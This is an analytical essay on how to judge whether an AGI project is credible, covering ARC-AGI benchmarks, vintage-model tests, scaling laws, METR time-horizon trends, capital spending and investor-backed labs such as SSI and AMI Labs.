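A narrow system can also do fairly well on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues report that the Tiny Recursive Model, a successor to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, scored 45% with only 7 million parameters and no general training. A middling score on that version is therefore very weak evidence about whether a project is on a path to AGI.

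The Foundation responds by continuing to make new tests. It built the private games of ARC-AGI-3 around mechanics that mostly do not appear in the public ones, so that practising on the public games would help less. This defence is reasonable but may not last long. ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for about five years, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 less than six months after the test's release. Some of that speed probably reflects real progress, which a good test should detect. Even so, funders are left with a test that is much better at ruling a system out than at ruling it in, because a very low score shows that a system lacks an ability many people have, but a system with a high score may still lack other abilities.

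It is also unclear which ability the games measure. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that results on ARC-AGI-3 depend more on perception than on planning. The Foundation denies that perception is what holds models back, because the same models can solve some of the games with the right harness. The dispute matters because a funder cares about the games only as a sign of other abilities. Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, warns that tests designed for people assume that every test-taker has the basic features of human intelligence. An AI system may not have them, so doing well at unfamiliar games does not prove that it could learn a trade.

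Chollet's school objects that tests of work can reward what a system already knows instead of its ability to learn. Chollet and colleagues argue that today's reasoning systems do well in fields where their training is thorough and a program can check the answers. Removing the Bitcoin paper from the training data would still leave a vast amount of writing on cryptography and electronic payments, and a system might succeed by combining pieces of it. Hawkins could answer that the Bitcoin paper's author did the same, and that employers pay people to do it. This is a good answer for anyone who accepts OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns valuable work, but it is less convincing for someone who wants to know how the system would cope in a field with little written material.

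The more serious difficulty for Hawkins is keeping later knowledge out of the test. To run the out-of-time test on a frontier model, someone would have to retrain the whole model on older text. Telling an existing model to ignore knowledge from after a certain date is much cheaper, but it does not work. *BioStudyBench* (2026) and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) both cite evidence that models still use later knowledge when it is causally related to the question. Developing puzzles also costs money. The Foundation tested 414 candidate games on paid volunteers to select its final 135. But once it has a set of hidden games, it can use them on any model that a company makes available.

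### Which of Hawkins's tests people have run

No one appears to have published a run of the Bitcoin test. The nearest attempts use "vintage" language models, trained only on old text. Interest in these models grew after February 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes assessing AI by whether it can independently rediscover known scientific breakthroughs.

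The independent researcher Michael Hla came closest to carrying this out, with a model trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it descriptions of physical effects that scientists of the time could already observe, along with the thought experiment about a lift that later helped Einstein towards general relativity. According to a newspaper report by 张 (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, the model mostly failed and imitated the phrasing of old physics texts, though it once produced the idea that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to light quanta. This version of the test required little agency from the model, because Hla chose the problems and supplied an important hint.

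The failure is weak evidence about larger systems. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the description of one model in the series, gives its size as 3.29 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models of any size are structurally incapable of the leap from sparse observations to new axioms. Hla's result is equally consistent with that view and with the model being too small.

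In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger vintage model with 13 billion parameters, trained on text from before 1931. They tested whether it could learn to write Python, a programming language created decades later, from a few examples. All of its correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, it was given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Vintage models improved slowly as they got larger.

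Even this model could supply details about the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, because some documents had the wrong date or contained later introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues found that modern software for transcribing old pages also sometimes inserts modern facts, while older software makes so many errors that a model learns only 30% as efficiently as it would from human transcriptions. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) offers a way to detect leaks by asking a model about 2,344 historical events and counting its correct answers about those after its cut-off. A vintage model that made a discovery would have to pass such a check before anyone could rule out a leak.

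Other researchers test existing models on newer questions. *BioStudyBench* uses only biomedical papers that first became public after June 2026, the latest training cut-off among the tested models. It discarded 95 candidate papers because earlier versions were already online. This approach is far cheaper than retraining a model, but the questions stop being new once developers train the next models on them. *Reconstruction* (2026) is closer to Hawkins's design because it gives a model the earlier literature behind a paper and asks for the paper's main idea, but it does not keep the paper itself out of the model's training data. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) compares results on papers from before and after each model's cut-off. It finds no strong sign that remembering the papers inflated the scores, though it cannot rule this out.

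An unsolved problem is the cleanest out-of-time test, because no answer exists that could have leaked into the training data. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to 张's report, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance, although one that drew on ideas already in the literature. The result meets Hawkins's demand for work that nobody had done before, which no vintage model has met. It does not test high agency, however, because Erdős had already found the problem.

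AI agents have done less well at high-agency research. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents worked as independent researchers for six days, with budgets of $3,000. They reviewed the literature, ran experiments and wrote papers competently enough, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and their papers received scores of "reject" or "strong reject".

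Nobody seems to have published a run of Hawkins's other two tests. The language-group test would take a lot of work, since someone has to check the training text for leaks in every language involved. Levine and colleagues limited their model mainly to English because they did not know documents in other languages well enough to check them. It is more surprising that nobody seems to have run the uncertainty test, since it requires no retraining and a tester can write a new rule book whenever the old one becomes familiar.

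### What a project must provide

Both schools need a running system to test, and it must be the system the claim is about or one built to the same design. In an out-of-time test, developers train a new model on old text, so the result is evidence about the design rather than the product a company sells. A design that needs more text than existed in 1911 might fail for that reason alone.

Outsiders then need access to the model, and for ARC-AGI-3 a company only has to let the testers use it. For an out-of-time test, they must also know what went into the training data, which companies seldom disclose in full. Access to the questions can also be limited. *Schema* (2026) reports results only on the 25 public games because the Foundation does not release the hidden ones for general academic use. Withholding them protects the games but makes it harder for independent researchers to check an official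 score.

Finally, both sides need a fixed procedure, including the harness, the number of attempts, the spending limit and the standard for success. Even careful testers find it hard to keep these fixed. After people submitted nearly a million results on the public games, the ARC Prize Foundation changed its human baseline from the second-best player to the median player and raised the maximum credit for a single level. The changes added only about half a percentage point to scores, and the Foundation explained them openly. A company that made a similar change to its own test just before announcing a success would deserve much less trust.

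A project that has only a plan cannot meet these conditions. Its team can say in advance what would count as success, but a funder deciding today would have no result to judge.

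## Judging by how results grow with time and resources

A claim that a project could produce AGI is about systems it has not built yet, so a series of results is better evidence than a single result, which describes one system at one moment. If a team has increased its computing power tenfold several times, and its results improved by a predictable amount each time, a funder has some reason to expect a similar improvement from the next tenfold increase.

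People who favour this method think a trend is better evidence than a good idea or a high score. Nobody can measure an idea before someone builds it, and a design with a high score may never improve again. A trend is based on measurements and gives a prediction about the next system that can be publicly proved wrong. Sustained improvement may also be rare, because AI programs have usually improved for a while and then levelled off. Few dead ends should therefore still be improving steadily after a thousandfold increase in resources. Rich Sutton (2019) adds in *The Bitter Lesson* that in chess, Go and speech recognition, general methods that could use more computing power eventually beat methods that relied on researchers' knowledge of the subject.

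### Predicting a large run from small ones

The best-studied trends are scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as computation, data or model size grows. For a language model, the error is its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word or piece of a word in text it has not seen. A common form is a power law plus a constant:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−b)

- L(C) is the loss of a model trained with an amount of computation C.
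- E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, because no one can predict text perfectly.
- A is the distance between the floor and the loss when C is 1.
- b determines how quickly that distance shrinks.

Researchers train several small models, measure each model's loss, and find the values of E, A and b that best fit the curve to the results. Then they put the planned model's budget into the formula.

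Suppose a team trains three models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation, and gets losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.28. Going from 1 unit to 10 cut the loss by 0.40. Going from 10 to 100 cut it by 0.32, which is 80% as much. If each further tenfold increase brings 80% of the previous gain, the fitted formula is:

L(C) = 1 + 2 × C^(−0.097)

For a run of 1,000,000 units, 10,000 times larger than anything the team has tried, the prediction is:

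L = 1 + 2 × 0.26 ≈ 1.52

Three runs are too few in practice. If the last small model had scored 2.30 instead of 2.28, the same calculation would put the floor at 1.4 and the large model's loss at 1.68. With enough careful runs, though, the method works even when the large model uses far more computation than the small ones. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

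### What people could see at OpenAI between 2018 and 2020

In June 2018 OpenAI released GPT, a language model with 117 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The company trained it to predict the next word in thousands of books and then adjusted it for particular tasks. The model beat the best earlier results on 9 of the 12 tasks tested. GPT-2, released in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and could attempt translation or answer questions about a passage without that adjustment. It did many of these tasks poorly, but OpenAI had trained it in four sizes, and the larger ones generally did better.

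In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss followed power laws in model size, data and computation, in some cases over a more than ten-million-fold range. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. They saw no sign of the trends ending, but noted that the trends would have to flatten eventually.

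GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, and its loss was close to what the earlier curve predicted. Its abilities grew less smoothly. A version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of two-digit additions right, while the full model got almost all of them right.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that these results suggested simple networks could become generally intelligent if made much larger, and that most researchers were ignoring them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis disagreed. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), they described a story in which someone adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. In GPT-3's continuation, the drinker is dead. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, compared scaling language models to building high-altitude aircraft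 to reach the Moon.

Later results supported Branwen. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that loss on the company's own code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, to about 0.91 for GPT-4. Once it fell below 0.8, models made major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems.

Even so, a careful funder in 2020 could have justified only a narrow prediction, that the next model would predict text better by a roughly known amount. OpenAI concedes that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. The 2020 scaling paper also contained some bad advice, to put most additional computation into larger models. In 2022 DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on far more text, and it outperformed the company's earlier 280-billion-parameter model for about the same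 computation. People also remember the GPT series partly because its trend continued, so to know how good a sign the trend was, one would have to count the promising trends that stopped as well.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Loss is difficult to relate to anything people do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses human working time instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

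METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks that a computer can score. It averages the times of those who succeed, and for some tasks it has to rely on experts' estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results, which has the form:

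P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here P is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and k determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. P is one half when t equals h. The curve can be shallow. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

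METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates. The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months, and public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

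The rest of that title says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's previous set of tasks could not reliably measure above 16 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Long tasks are scarce, and METR more often has to guess how long they would take a person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested in April that the chart might soon be obsolete. The harder tasks have kept it useful for longer, but timing people on tasks that last days or weeks is slow and expensive.

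### From 27 hours to a working month

Someone who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. To find out when a model would reach a horizon that long, divide it by today's horizon and count the doublings:

167 / 27 ≈ 6.2

log₂(6.2) ≈ 2.63 doublings

2.63 × 3.6 ≈ 9.5 months

Counting from METR's report of 20 November 2026, this gives early September 2027.

The projected date depends heavily on both the current time horizon and the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size in the 27-hour figure gives a wide range of dates, and so does returning to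 the older doubling time.

| Horizon now | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Time to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 3.6 months | 2.6 | 9.5 months |
| 12 hours | 3.6 months | 3.8 | 14 months |
| 62 hours | 3.6 months | 1.4 | 5 months |
| 27 hours | 7 months | 2.6 | 18 months |

The estimated rate of growth also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

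The calculation makes several further assumptions:

- Succeeding half the time is enough. If the ratio between Opus 4.5's two horizons still applied, requiring 80% success would add about a year.
- A month of work is like a day of work, only longer. METR counts only connected tasks, so a thousand one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task. A month-long project may also require abilities that a 27-hour task never tests, such as realising in the third week that the original aim was wrong.
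- The person in the comparison is new to the project. METR's human testers have little context, and an experienced employee could often do the same task much faster.
- Computing power, money and better methods keep arriving as quickly as they have recently.

Even if all of this holds, the result is a date for well-specified tasks, mostly in software.

### Whether the trend carries over to other work

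Tasks that a program can score are the easiest for METR to build a curve from and the easiest for developers to train models on, so METR's trend could be much better than progress on other kinds of task. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the trend with internal data from Google and OpenAI. After an adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools, agents could handle real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

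To study tasks that require judgment, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A defender of the trend can reply that a fixed gap only causes a delay. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, although the horizons in those fields started at different levels. Even on designing evaluations, METR now rates newer models as "borderline above the bar", whereas the models of a year ago were clearly below it.

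This reply only works if real work improves at the same rate, and Naam finds that the gap at 80% success is widening. Progress looks better at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in March 2026 its agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that in October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. So the length of task they could finish 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months, although OpenAI's staff may also have changed which tasks they handed over. Agents' ability to sometimes finish long tasks may be improving faster than their reliability on short ones. That helps an employer who can check the work quickly and throw away the failures, but it helps much less where checking takes as long as doing the job.

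### Marcus's objection and curves that bend

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Marcus argued that scaling laws are observations that might not hold forever, unlike laws of nature such as gravity. He compared them to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. He also argued that the quantities that had improved did not measure real comprehension, and that deep learning might already be close to diminishing returns.

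Marcus is right that a scaling law is an observation. Researchers choose the constants to fit past results, and nothing in the formula guarantees that the next result will fit. But an observation can hold for a long time. Moore's law held for more than 50 years, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, although Moore changed the doubling time from one year to two.

The forecast of diminishing returns has held up badly. Four years later, models from the same line of work were solving open problems in mathematics, and their horizons on software tasks were doubling faster than before. Marcus could still point out that adding computation to the 2020 recipe was not enough. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss figures barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Progress in that period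 came mainly from further training after the initial stage, especially training models to reason. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl also found in 2025, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, that recent gains had come largely without bigger training runs. In 2026, the loss fell sharply again. A funder who followed only the loss curve would have thought OpenAI was stuck during some of its most productive years.

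Growth in time horizons has also changed pace, but so far it has sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, from about tenfold a year, as companies ran out of room to expand reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. The slowdown had not appeared by November, when time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

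METR fits an exponential curve because it has seen no slowing. It rejects an S-shaped curve because the early part of one looks exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a reasonable way to choose a formula, but for the same reason the data cannot be used to estimate how far away a ceiling is.

### Where AGI would be on the curve

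Loss curves and time-horizon charts do not show what level would count as AGI. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when its loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says it does not know what they will be. A 167-hour horizon on software tasks would not satisfy the AGI definition in OpenAI's charter, which covers most economically valuable work, or ARC Prize's, which concerns how efficiently a system learns.

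The scale itself is also uncertain. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as temperature does in degrees Celsius. An increase in horizon from one hour to two and an increase from 80 hours to 160 are both doublings, but nobody knows whether they are equal steps towards AGI. The last few doublings might be much harder than the earlier ones, or they might be much easier, because an agent that can plan and correct its mistakes for two weeks may be able to continue for four.

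One reply is that people can set the threshold for AGI themselves. Someone who accepts OpenAI's definition could choose a horizon, a success rate and a representative sample of occupations, and measure how far models are from meeting them. The trend could then help them judge progress toward AGI, but only under that definition, and only after someone had built tests for the other occupations.

Another reply is that a trend can at least rule out very early dates. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. But such a limit is only as reliable as the doubling time used to calculate it, which has since roughly halved.

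### Projects that have no curve yet

In June 2018, there was only one data point for GPT, so a funder who required a trend would have rejected it. The same funder would reject any new design today. Requiring a trend therefore favours whichever approach already has the most data.

A new team can often cheaply plot how its results improve with computation by training models at 1, 10 and 100 units and comparing them with an established design at the same sizes. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) made a similar comparison and found that an older design, the LSTM, predicted the first words of a passage about as well as the transformer used in the GPT series, but soon stopped benefiting from additional context. Comparing slopes can therefore show a difference that one early score would miss. A new design that starts behind but improves faster may deserve more money than its scores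 suggest.

Growth curves do not help in judging every project. NARS, Wang's reasoning system, learns from experience while it runs, and its loss on a fixed collection of text would measure little of what Wang wants from it. A brain simulation may show no useful behaviour until it is nearly complete. The lack of a curve is therefore weak evidence against such projects, and a funder has to judge them some other way.

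### One project's trend or the whole field's

METR's chart plots leading models from several companies. A company's model can be on the trend line because the company has found something special or because it uses the same methods as everyone else, and the chart cannot show which.

Evidence on algorithmic progress suggests that much of the trend comes from the field as a whole rather than from any one project. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result about sixfold each year. At that rate, a result that needs 36 units of computation today will need one unit in two years, so a rival that learns the new methods can catch up with far less money. Such methods do seem to spread. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi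 K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models, which is less time than the time horizon takes to double.

Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research because researchers need it to try out ideas.

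Results have kept improving partly because researchers keep finding better methods, and nobody can schedule those discoveries. This weakens the case for relying on a trend instead of new ideas. Thousands of researchers may together produce insights at a fairly steady rate, while any one laboratory may go two years without a good one. Extrapolating the trend is therefore safer for the whole field than for a single project.

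A single project can still have its own trend. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research but considered that share very uncertain. Naam points out that Anthropic also started behind the frontier and was catching up, which can make a company's trend steeper without giving it a lasting advantage.

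Outsiders cannot easily check a result like this. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when one includes models that Anthropic has not released, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. According to Naam, OpenAI has published more detailed data than Anthropic, and Google is starting to do the same. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capability index, while Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. The periods differ, so the gap may reflect the whole field speeding up.

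A funder can get better evidence by asking the team to predict the results of a large run. Before the run, the team would give an outside evaluator its small-run results, its fitted formula, and the loss and test scores it expects. If the predictions are accurate, the team understands how its own design scales. To show that it has something its rivals lack, it would also have to get better results than they do from the same amount of computation, and keep doing so after they have had time to copy its methods.

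## Judging by the plan, the team and the money

When the US government committed to building an atomic bomb in 1942, nobody had a bomb to test, so officials had to judge the physics, the plan and the people. Someone deciding whether to fund a new AGI laboratory is in a similar position, and may have to choose years before tests or trends can help.

There is a good case for judging a project by its plan, team and funding. A plan shows whether a team knows what it still has to do. The founders' earlier work matters because a project with no settled method depends heavily on the people who will choose one. An investor who has seen a laboratory's unpublished results may know far more than the public and stands to lose money by being wrong, so their decision whether to invest could be better evidence than a test score the laboratory chose to publish.

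### Surface area

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas ask how to tell whether AGI is close enough for a huge, concentrated effort to finish it. Their answer depends on the problem's "surface area", meaning how far it divides into parts that people can work on at the same time. In some scientific problems, each discovery has to wait for the one before, so extra researchers make little difference. Money can speed up a problem that has many separate parts.

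Levin and Maas use the atomic bomb as their main example. They argue that if the United States had started in 1932, it probably would not have had a working bomb by 1935, even if it had spent 40% of its GDP, because the science was too immature for anyone to know how to divide up the money. By 1942, physicists could name the remaining problems, such as enriching uranium and working the metals, and assign them to different teams. The project cost about 0.4% of GDP at its peak. By this standard, a credible roadmap to AGI exists once researchers can name the remaining problems and engineers can start working on them, a stage Levin and Maas call the runway.

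They describe three possibilities. The field may be approaching the runway but still need more basic research, which in 2020 they thought most likely. It may already be on the runway, for instance if a much larger GPT-3 would be enough. Or there may be no runway, because AGI depends on one last discovery that takes few resources to apply. In that case no plan could list the missing step, and judging projects by their plans would work badly.

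Levin and Maas consider the last possibility unlikely because the most comparable projects, including the Apollo programme and the Human Genome Project, all needed large-scale engineering. This argument is weak because they chose those projects for their size, which ruled out any discovery made by two people at a blackboard.

### The signs in 2020 and now

In 2020, almost none of the leading laboratories or researchers described AGI as fully theorised or offered a full engineering roadmap. No AI laboratory had secured even billions of dollars a year in funding, although five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion a year on research and development and could have provided it. There were no credible rumours of a secret government project. Levin and Maas inferred from this that the best-informed people did not think the field had reached the runway.

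They also proposed six signals for later observers to check. The evidence in 2026 is mixed.

| Signal | What would suggest a large surface area | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-problems | Researchers can list parts that would together produce AGI | Prominent researchers disagree about whether a major idea is missing |
| Production function | They know how results grow with computation, data and time | Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but not the loss at which AGI would appear |
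| Capital | Progress depends more on equipment than on discoveries | Companies buy enormous amounts of equipment, but much of the progress comes from better methods |
| Parallel approaches | Teams have several ways round each obstacle | Laboratories with very different designs have raised billions |
| Feedback | Teams can try an idea and learn quickly whether it works | Fast for short software tasks, slow for work that takes weeks |
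| Behaviour of key actors | Laboratories and governments suddenly commit far more money | Companies have increased their spending many times over |

The last signal has changed the most. Levin and Maas calculated that 0.4% of US GDP would be about $80 billion a year, and considered an effort on that scale "effectively beyond the means of the private sector." *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists how much four companies expect to spend this year on data centres, equipment and other fixed assets.

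| Company | Forecast for 2026 | Multiple of $80 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 2.8 |
| Google | $195–205 billion | 2.4–2.6 |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 2.1 |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 1.7–1.8 |
| Total | $720–740 billion | 9.0–9.3 |

The US economy has grown by roughly half in dollar terms since 2020, so 0.4% of it is now closer to $125 billion. The total is still about six times that benchmark, and each company exceeds it alone, so Levin and Maas were wrong about what private companies could afford.

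### What the spending is evidence of

The two sums are not quite comparable. The $80 billion was for one project with one goal, while much of the current spending is on computers that customers rent. According to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, Amazon's cloud business grew 39% in a year, to $46 billion a quarter. According to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, the four companies' operations generated $498 billion in the first nine months of 2026, almost exactly what they invested. A company could make these investments even if it expected AI to remain only a useful office tool, or because its rivals had made them.

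Other informed people have doubts. After the latest quarterly results, the four companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* cites a November survey in which only 16% of fund managers wanted companies to increase capital spending, and 52% expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months. But PYMNTS also surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large US companies, and none planned to reduce their AI budget. They are all judging whether AI will pay off financially, not whether it will become AGI.

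If the lack of money in 2020 was evidence against a runway, its arrival has to be some evidence for one. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the spending would be without a runway. In 2020 AI laboratories sold very little, so a budget of tens of billions would have been hard to explain except as a bet on something like AGI. Today sales explain much of the spending. Suppose spending like this had a 90% chance of happening if the field is on the runway and a 60% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, which would raise a 20% chance that the field is on the runway to about 27%. These percentages are invented, but a figure much lower than 60% is hard to defend when the companies have so many paying customers.

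The lack of money may also have misled people in 2020. OpenAI's early scaling results were already public, and the computation for GPT-3 had cost an estimated $12 million. Anyone who waited for the richest companies to commit would have missed the time when a small grant made the most difference. Backers can also commit too early, as Levin and Maas think the US Strategic Computing Initiative did in the 1980s.

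### The 2012 roadmap

If spending is a poor guide to how close AGI is, one can try to list the remaining steps. Adams and colleagues made the best-known attempt at a shared roadmap for the field. They could not draw the usual single route because they had no agreed starting point or target.

So they instead drew a landscape with two axes, one based on Jean Piaget's stages of a child's individual development and the other on Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from the people and tools around them. On it they placed scenarios such as learning unfamiliar video games, attending preschool, and following lessons in a real high school class. In another, a robot had to enter a stranger's house, find the kitchen and make coffee. Nilsson's employment test was near the far corner.

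The roadmap also lists 14 areas of competence, from perception to social interaction, but deliberately doesn't put them in order. Researchers who work with robots often start with perception and movement, while those who favour logic start with language and inference, so any fixed order would have favoured one group. Leaving the order out was sensible, because language models later did well in school examinations before robots could reliably find their way round an unfamiliar kitchen, which is not how children develop. But without an order, a funder can't use the roadmap to tell whether a team is taking the right next step.

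Adams and colleagues suggested a rough way to measure progress. If a system did well on tasks covering 25% of the competence areas, in several scenarios, its makers could claim interesting progress. Covering 50% would be very substantial progress, and 90% would mean they were almost at AGI. This measure counts every area equally, but Adams and colleagues also warned that some designs cannot be extended, so the last 10% might need a different design. They accepted that they had no precise measure and that their list of areas was probably neither necessary nor sufficient.

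The roadmap listed what a finished system should be able to do. By "roadmap", Levin and Maas mean a list of engineering problems whose solution would lead to such a system. Physicists had a list like that in 1942, but the AGI researchers who met in 2009 did not.

### Laboratories funded before they had a product

Investors now back many laboratories, which they call neolabs, that have little more than a research idea and well-known founders. The venture firm Leonis Capital counted 119, which had raised $94.3 billion since 2024, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a narrower count by The Economist of 29 laboratories with $23 billion. Fewer than 35% of the 29 had anything on sale.

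Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has disclosed less than most. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. On its website, SSI promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and says it will advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. It gives no method, milestones or dates. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Sutskever told associates he had found a "different mountain to climb" from OpenAI's. Investors valued the company at $5 billion in September 2024 and about $32 billion in 2025.

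In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI after "obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research", and that its new chips would increase SSI's computing power tenfold. NVIDIA did not disclose how much it invested. Singh repeats The Economist's figure of $5 billion, which would bring SSI's total to $8 billion, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total at $7 billion.

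Levin and Maas advise watching for this kind of change in behaviour. Sutskever argued in November 2025 that AI was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an age of research, in which progress needs new ideas. Eight months later he said that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". If he is right, SSI has found one of the missing ideas and can now use money productively.

Outsiders have very little evidence to check this against. SSI had given no public demonstration in the two years before NVIDIA invested, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026). 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reports that the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model in August 2026, but no release seems to have followed. That counts against Baker's information more than against SSI, because SSI had not promised anything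 by a particular date.

AMI Labs has revealed more about its thinking. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, leads the company, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*. It aims to build systems that understand the physical world, using designs that go beyond predicting text. The aim has no stages, but AMI has taken a side on a question that others can investigate. If language models keep getting better at physical reasoning, which outsiders can observe, the case for AMI's approach weakens. Outsiders would need AMI's own results to find out whether its alternative works.

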